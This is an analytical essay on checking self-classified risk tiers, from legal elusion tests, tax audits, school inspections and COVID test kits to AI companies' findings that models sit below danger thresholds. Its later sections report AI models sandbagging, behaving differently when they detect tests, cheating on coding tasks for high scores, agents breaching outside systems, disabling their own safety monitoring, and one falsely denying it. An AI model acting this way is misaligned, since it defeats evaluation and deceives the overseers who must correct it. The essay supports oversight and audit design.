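If each audit took as much work as a full review, 120 audits would nearly double the workload of an overseer that already does 130 reviews of the high tier. The overseer finds 80 dangerous systems in those reviews and would find about three in the audits. If it could do only 130 reviews and audits in total, doing the audits would be a mistake, because the 10 reviews left for the high tier would uncover only about six dangerous systems.

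But the auditor only has to establish what a system does and which tier that puts it in, which usually takes less work than establishing whether it is safe. For the bank models, the first took two hours and the second took 200. If an audit takes a tenth of the work of a full review, 120 audits take as much work as 12 reviews, which would have found about seven dangerous systems in the high tier. The overseer could also spread the audits over four years, as long as the rule and the products don't change much in that time.

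In return, the authority gets an estimate of its scheme's sensitivity and some deterrence. A provider considering a false answer would face a 14% chance of an audit, so a €1 million fine would cost it €138,000 on average, compared with €20,000 if the authority audited 2% of the tier. These benefits seem to justify missing seven systems if nobody has audited the tier before. Once an audit has found few errors, the authority could reasonably do fewer audits.

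### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Lawyers in the United States already audit the documents they exclude. Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over its relevant documents. A large company may have millions of documents to search, so its lawyers use search terms or software to exclude most of them. In an elusion test, they draw a random sample of the excluded documents and count how many are relevant.

In a patent dispute over cooling fans worn round the neck, the two sides were "bitterly divided" over emails, according to the law firm Sidley. A January 2023 order, described in a decision on FindLaw, required the company Deal Genius to run an elusion test, hand over any relevant documents it found, and disclose how many documents it had excluded and how many it had sampled.

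A federal magistrate judge ordered a more thorough test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018). It combines 500 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that software excluded before anyone read them. An expert on the case classifies all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The lawyers then estimate recall, the legal term for sensitivity. An estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but the importance of the missed documents also matters. If the sample suggests that the review missed many important documents, the review continues and the lawyers may have to repeat the test.

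*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article by a specialist who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, uses a made-up example to show why the sample should include documents that people have already read. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and software excludes another 4 million unread. An elusion sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, which suggests 80,000 among all 4 million. Recall is then 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But if a tenth of the documents marked relevant are not, and 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant, the review found 225,000 relevant documents and missed 380,000, so recall is 37%. Courts in two large lawsuits, over assaults on Uber passengers and the price of insulin, rejected plans that relied on an elusion sample alone.

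A real review produced a gap almost as large. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes a June 2026 study in which the elusion test suggested that a team of 24 reviewers had found 100% of the relevant documents. A blind sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. An overseer would make the same mistake if it audited only the systems that no official had examined and left out those that an official had cleared.

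### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects many tax returns for audit because they look suspicious, but it also audits a random sample. The sample was about 45,000 returns for 2001, between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2006 to 2015, and usually about 4,000 a year since then, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

The random audits show how accurate ordinary returns are, which audits of suspicious returns cannot. GAO analysed the results for 2014 and 2015 and estimated that 65% of people with income from their own business had under-reported it. An estimated 1.9 million taxpayers reported a loss or no income, in effect putting themselves in the lowest tier. The audits moved about 37% of them into a higher income category, sometimes a much higher one. The IRS can't reliably tell how many of the errors were deliberate.

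Random audits also improve how the IRS selects suspicious returns. *The IRS's Intensified Audit Attack* explains that an earlier random programme supplied data for a computer score, which compared each line of a return with averages for similar taxpayers. The IRS now uses AI models to draw its research sample. For 2021, it picked 1,500 returns at random from groups covering the whole population, and another 2,500 whose filers, according to the models, probably owed much more tax. This is similar to sampling near the line. IRS officials accept that the smaller samples make their estimates less certain.

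Random audits are vulnerable when money is short. The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) reports that the IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff in the 2025 fiscal year. The agency's small-business division started no new audits between March and September 2025. Its examiners carry out the random audits, so the freeze may well have delayed those too.

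### English schools without routine inspection

From 2012 to 2020, the British government exempted state primary and secondary schools in England from routine inspection if they were rated "outstanding". Ofsted, the inspectorate, could still visit a school if test results, complaints or other data raised concerns.

After the exemption ended, Ofsted gave 371 of these schools a full graded inspection in 2021-22, and 308 of them lost their outstanding rating, according to Tes' *Ofsted* (2022). Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) gives the results as 17% still outstanding, 62% good, 17% requiring improvement and 4% inadequate. Schools rated good had never been exempt, so by the exemption's standard all 308 were in the wrong tier. But most had dropped only one grade, so the 21% of inspected schools that fell below good are a better measure of serious failure.

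Ofsted had started with the schools that had gone longest without an inspection, more than 13 years on average, so they may not have been typical. The inspection framework had also changed to put more weight on the curriculum, so some schools may have lost the rating without getting worse. Others may have declined years earlier under a different head teacher.

Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times without finding enough reason to visit. During the exemption, it carried out 2,900 inspections of outstanding schools that had raised concerns or changed substantially. About 20% of those inspections ended with a grade below good, compared with 21% for the schools inspected in 2021-22. If the risk assessments had worked well, the schools they never flagged should have done much better than the flagged ones. This suggests that the data were a poor substitute for a visit, though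 the comparison is rough because the frameworks and the gaps between inspections differed.

Later results were milder. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) reports that 21% of the outstanding schools given a graded inspection in 2022-23 kept the rating. In 2023-24, 39% kept it and only 6% fell below good. These figures include some schools that had never been exempt. Of the formerly exempt schools, 30% kept the rating over the three years.

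Whittaker reports in *More ‘outstanding’ schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?* that Ofsted said there was "no clear reason" for the improvement. John Jerrim, an education researcher, suggested that it might be because Ofsted had first visited the schools that had gone longest without an inspection. He and a former inspector also suspected that inspectors had become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to a headteacher's death. The head of a group of schools thought schools had learned to "play the game" under the new framework. If inspectors did become more lenient, the later figures understate the number of wrong ratings.

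Ofsted visited the longest-uninspected schools first. This was a sensible way to find problems quickly, but it made the 83% a poor estimate for the whole group. If Ofsted had picked 371 of the 3,400 exempt schools at random, it could have estimated the share that no longer deserved the rating to within about 4 percentage points, at least by that year's standards.

### Self-certified COVID tests

Early in the pandemic, EU law let manufacturers certify their own rapid COVID tests, except for home-use kits, which normally needed an outside assessment. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, a German government institute, led laboratory tests of 122 kits between September 2020 and April 2021.

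*Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Technicians tested every kit on a panel of 50 samples pooled from patients' swabs. To pass, a kit had to detect at least 75% of the samples with the most virus, those in which PCR detected it within 25 cycles of amplification. There were 17 or 18 such samples, depending on the version of the panel.

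Of the 122 kits, 26 (21%) failed. Two of them detected nothing, and another two showed a faint line for every sample and even for plain buffer solution. Yet the makers of nearly all the kits on the market claimed a sensitivity above 90% in their instructions. Scheiblauer and colleagues suggest that makers may have tested their kits on samples with a lot of virus, or on very few samples. Germany's health system stopped paying for kits that failed.

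The institute chose the kits from a list rather than at random, so the 21% is not an estimate for the whole market. The list covered kits whose makers wanted the health system to pay for them and had documented that they met minimum standards. Kits not on the list may have been worse. The technicians also counted unclear results as positive, which favoured the kits, and could not check whether quality varied between batches.

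The makers had followed the classification rule, which allowed them to certify the kits themselves. If the kits were in the wrong tier, the error was in the rule. The regulation that replaced that rule in May 2022 puts COVID tests in its highest risk class, which requires an outside assessment and independent laboratory testing.

### The burden on compliant firms

In an audit of 120 systems from the example, about 117 would belong in the low tier. Their providers would have to answer questions although they had done nothing wrong, and complaints about this can end a programme. *National Research Program* reports that the IRS's earlier random audits stopped amid cost overruns and complaints that they were intrusive.

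When the IRS restarted random audits for 2001, it tried to reduce the burden. GAO's *Tax Administration* explains that staff first collected data from the agency's own files and from third parties, then decided whether they needed to audit the taxpayer. This reduced the burden less than the IRS had expected. The agency accepted only 5.5% of the returns as accurate without an audit and chose another 3.9% for audits by post.

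A product regulator could probably spare more firms, because it can read advertisements and instructions without contacting anyone. Under the AI Act, an authority could then request the provider's written assessment of its exemption and close the clear cases on that basis. A formal evaluation requires "sufficient reason", which probably means something more than random selection, such as an assessment that contradicts the provider's own website.

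### When auditors miss the same errors

An audit misses a misclassified system if the auditors make the same mistake as the person who classified it. If auditors recognise only half of the dangerous systems they examine, the overseer needs about 240 audits for a 95% chance of finding one. If n audits find none, the upper bound on the share of dangerous systems doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

The IRS has tried to measure how much its examiners miss by comparing their results and estimating what the best examiner would have found in every return. This adjustment raises the estimate of individuals' under-reported tax from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so by the agency's estimate the random audits missed nearly half. The higher figure may still be too low, because the method can't detect errors that every examiner misses. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with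 incomes above $30 million and generally found different problems from the regular examiners.

Expert auditors can also be wrong. In the document study that Cameron describes, one expert judged 1,000 documents blind and marked 73 as relevant. After reading an AI system's reasons for classifying some documents differently, he added 10 more. Either he had missed 12% of the relevant documents or the AI's reasons had persuaded him to add some irrelevant ones, and the study had no second expert to decide which. An overseer could give part of its sample to a second team with different training, without showing that team the first team's answers. It could also include a few systems that it already knows to be dangerous and count how many the auditors catch.

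None of this reveals an error in the official rule itself if every auditor applies that rule. An audit of the COVID kits' legal class could have found all 122 correctly placed. The overseer therefore needs to set the rule aside for part of the sample and test whether the product itself is dangerous, as the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut did. Each test may cost as much as a full review, so the overseer might be able to afford tests for only 12 of the 120 systems. Twelve tests would probably miss a rare fault, but they would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one if faults were as common as among the COVID kits.

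## Checking an AI company's finding that a model is below a danger threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models against their capability thresholds, and a model they find to be below a threshold does not need the safeguards attached to that threshold. An official who doubts a hiring program's tier can compare the program's instructions with its advertisements, but documents can't establish what a model is able to do, so someone has to test it. If the model fails the test, it may lack the ability, or the test may not have brought the ability out.

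### Thresholds, tests and signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds. Version 3.4, from July, was still current on 2 December. A model crosses the first threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The third concerns models that people rely on heavily and that could commit sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences. The fourth concerns models that automate research.

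The fourth threshold is the most precise. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation doubled the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress into one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, together they make training nine times as effective. At double the pace, training would become 81 times as effective (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it also means that models could do much of a company's research and still be below it.

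OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one with Critical capability could open new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned models, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
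| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Not required below the line | For weapons, filters that block dangerous help, vetting of exempt users, extra security | Safeguards for the particular danger, before release (High) or already during development (Critical) | Safeguards tied to the particular level |

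The companies generally start with automated tests and add work by human experts. Anthropic says it cannot specify far in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Tests go out of date quickly, but unless the company publishes the pass mark beforehand, outsiders can't check whether it changed the mark after seeing the result.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of it afterwards. The policy requires a full outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. If Anthropic finds that the model is below the threshold, the policy therefore doesn't require the outside review that might have corrected that finding. The trust can still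 ask for a review, but it had not done so for the August 2026 risk report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

The other two companies also rely on their own staff. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the company's new governance section thin and finds little external accountability. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

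### From a test result to safeguards

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its conclusion on the views of experts and on several days of internal tests, which had shown large gains in coding and cybersecurity. It published the conclusion without scores, so outsiders could not judge how close Astra was to the threshold.

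OpenAI had placed the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at High. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI took two main extra precautions. First, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Second, it extended its automated monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. For models at Sol's level, it requires monitoring during evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

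Those consequences are burdensome, and a finding of High would have avoided many of them. OpenAI had a reason to find Astra below the threshold and did not, which counts in its favour. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved the October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short in tests of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

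### How a low finding can be wrong

Testers may fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, more tools, extra training and repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack in 5% of attempts. Ten attempts have about a 60% chance of all failing, and the testers may then record that the model can't do it. An attacker who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. By the rule of three, testers would need about 60 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 5%, and long tasks are expensive to repeat that often.

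Anthropic's first policy had more specific rules for this check, such as using 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before the threshold. The company replaced them in October 2024 because specific methods might become outdated and the science could not support a precise buffer.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did in the company's automated audit of its behaviour. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, so it may not have become much more likely to detect tests. Counting comments can't settle this, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

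thezvi describes an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. On coding tasks impossible to solve honestly, this model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the task as a test for cheating. The same instructions made little difference to the version without the extra training. Anthropic had distorted the model deliberately, and the experiment measured its conduct rather than its abilities. The corresponding danger for a capability threshold is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

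The third problem is saturation. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the company can no longer use that test to show that the model is below a threshold and has to rely on other evidence. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities, examined the result in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

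The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the original question.

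Anthropic did not follow up in the same way with the employees who had given the lowest answer, so the procedure could correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates, which is a small version of verification bias. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations. METR also objected to the survey's wording, which asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

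METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, based on its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Without such outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. The finding appears to be right, but Anthropic's published evidence did not establish it.

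Anthropic has since built a harder test from its own past research problems, leaving out those that Mythos Preview solved reliably. thezvi reports that Mythos Preview diagnosed 54.8% of the problems, the later Mythos 5 50.3%, and an unreleased model 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Outsiders can follow these scores, but the 85% threshold is a judgement, and the test may be unusually hard for models closely related to Mythos Preview because of how the problems were chosen.

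Finally, a model can improve after the company has tested it, because better software around the model can let it use more tools, work for longer or check its own answers. Anthropic's 2024 policy scheduled a new assessment once six months of these improvements had accumulated. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and between reports it analyses released models only if a new one is significantly more capable. An old model with much better tools could therefore go months without a new assessment.

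A finding that one model is below a threshold can also quickly stop being true of the product line. In its November 2025 safety report for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI rated the model below High for cybersecurity but expected its models to reach that level soon. Less than three months later, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. GPT-5.3-Codex was a new model, so the change doesn't measure how much GPT-5.1-Codex-Max improved after release.

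### Applying safeguards in case of doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, although it had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not for this one. This was the first use of the opposite default, in which a company applies the safeguards unless it can show they are unnecessary.

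A simple calculation shows the appeal. Let p be the chance that a model is over the threshold, S the cost of the safeguards, and H the harm that they would prevent if it is. On average, the safeguards are worth their cost if

$$p > \frac{S}{H}$$

If safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm from a model above the danger threshold, a company should apply them whenever the chance that its model is above the threshold exceeds 1%. An employee survey whose lowest answer option is "below 50%" can't show whether it does.

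OpenAI has taken the same approach. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) explains that it treats its recent models as High for biology. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it also treated as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution, without definite evidence that the model had reached the threshold. With Astra, OpenAI extended this approach to the Critical level and to a model still in development. Anthropic went further in November 2026, when it delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on new protections. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

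The drawback is over-classification. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Much of that work is legitimate, because defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers. Anthropic therefore offers vetted security professionals three tiers of access with fewer restrictions. The people affected notice and complain, as they do with other over-classification.

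Precaution doesn't help if poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look far below the threshold, because nobody will have doubts to act on. The company also decides how much doubt calls for precaution, and it can rewrite that rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That could be true, but the change leaves outsiders with a weaker promise to hold the company to.

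thezvi expects companies to adjust a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. His objection is that a commitment made in advance is supposed to hold even when the company later thinks the case shouldn't count.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

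OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Paying users could use it to write and debug code, but OpenAI withheld full automated access and limited high-risk security work to vetted professionals, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law (Fortune, 2026). The law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with High cyber capability, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had classified the model as High but did not appear to have added those safeguards before release.

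OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had clarified its intention in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

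The dispute was therefore partly about a second finding that the model was below a threshold, this time for long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading has some logic, because a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to do damage. However, OpenAI explained the ambiguous rule in the same document that announced its decision, so it was interpreting the rule while it had a product waiting to be released. The Midas Project could make its case by comparing two public documents, without access to the model. To test the claim about autonomy, it would have had to run long, expensive experiments and agree with OpenAI on what counts as long-range.

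### Models inside the company

A company may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best public ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Before staff could use it widely, Anthropic carried out a review that thezvi describes as much shorter than the one before a public release. The review was mostly discussions among key people and relied largely on evidence from earlier versions. Anthropic first allowed limited use in places with better controls.

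Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any it has already analysed publicly. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, not when it first uses the model. If Anthropic decides the extra risk isn't significant, the policy doesn't require it to publish anything about the model. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) adds an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

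A company can also sort its own activities into tiers. Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every activity in which a model used tools. Then OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some research, isolating its test environments and widening its monitoring. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is revising its framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it.

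By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government didn't learn of this until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two later cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be benign persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

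In those two cases, nobody had asked the agents to do anything dangerous. Capability thresholds are about whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and a model well below them can still overstep its authority in ordinary work. The 19 cases don't show how often this happens. To work that out, OpenAI would also have to disclose how many tasks its agents carried out and how many of those tasks somebody checked.

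A safeguard can also be missing where the company believes it is working. Since May 2025 Anthropic has used filters to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Until April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges, which also did not go through the usual logging and review.

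Anthropic later had another model read everything the people had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the models. The company had correctly decided that its models needed the filters, but in February it wrongly assumed the filters were in place and rated the remaining risk of people using the models to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low". In August it changed that rating to "low". An outside test of the public product would not have found the gap.

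### Why outsiders should repeat the tests

Random sampling works for 870 systems but would save little at a company that releases perhaps six major models a year, because an overseer could check all six. If it did and found every classification correct, the same calculation as for a clean audit would rule out only error rates above about 39%. Even this assumes that next year's models will resemble this year's, which is unlikely when their abilities are growing.

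It is more useful to have several teams test the same model. Suppose a single team has a 40% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If three teams' mistakes were independent, the chance that all would miss it would be 0.4³, or about 6%. But some causes of failure affect everyone, such as a model that recognises tests, or tasks that all the teams borrowed from the same source. Suppose a shared cause defeats every team 20% of the time, and otherwise each team independently misses the ability 25% of the time. One team still has a 40% chance of missing it (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). For three teams, the chance is

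$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25^3 \approx 0.21$$

The second and third teams together cut the risk of a miss almost in half, but no number of similar teams could get it below 20%. An overseer would gain more from a team that uses different methods, such as retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities or giving experts several weeks with it.

Some repeat testing already happens. In the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. In both cases the developer controls access to the model, so it could choose testers who are likely to agree with it.

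METR's review of the Opus 4.6 finding shows how limited an outside check can be. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. It did not use that right, but METR wants it removed from future reviews. METR began the review in March and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a far more capable model that the review did not cover. METR also relied on evidence from months of public use of Opus 4.6, which does not exist for a model that has not been released publicly.

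### What three states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries give an outside body some view of unreleased models, but the companies write them and the office doesn't test the models itself.

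In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for California's law and the EU's code of practice, separate from its Preparedness Framework. The new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework. Anyone checking whether OpenAI followed its rules now has to read both documents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers of large frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. That is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, so the fine alone would do little to deter a company that expected to gain from finding its model below a danger threshold.

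Illinois has a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. A review of that kind could confirm that Anthropic surveyed its 16 employees and that the right people signed the result. To find out whether the model was below the threshold, auditors under the Illinois law would have to test it themselves or have someone else do it.
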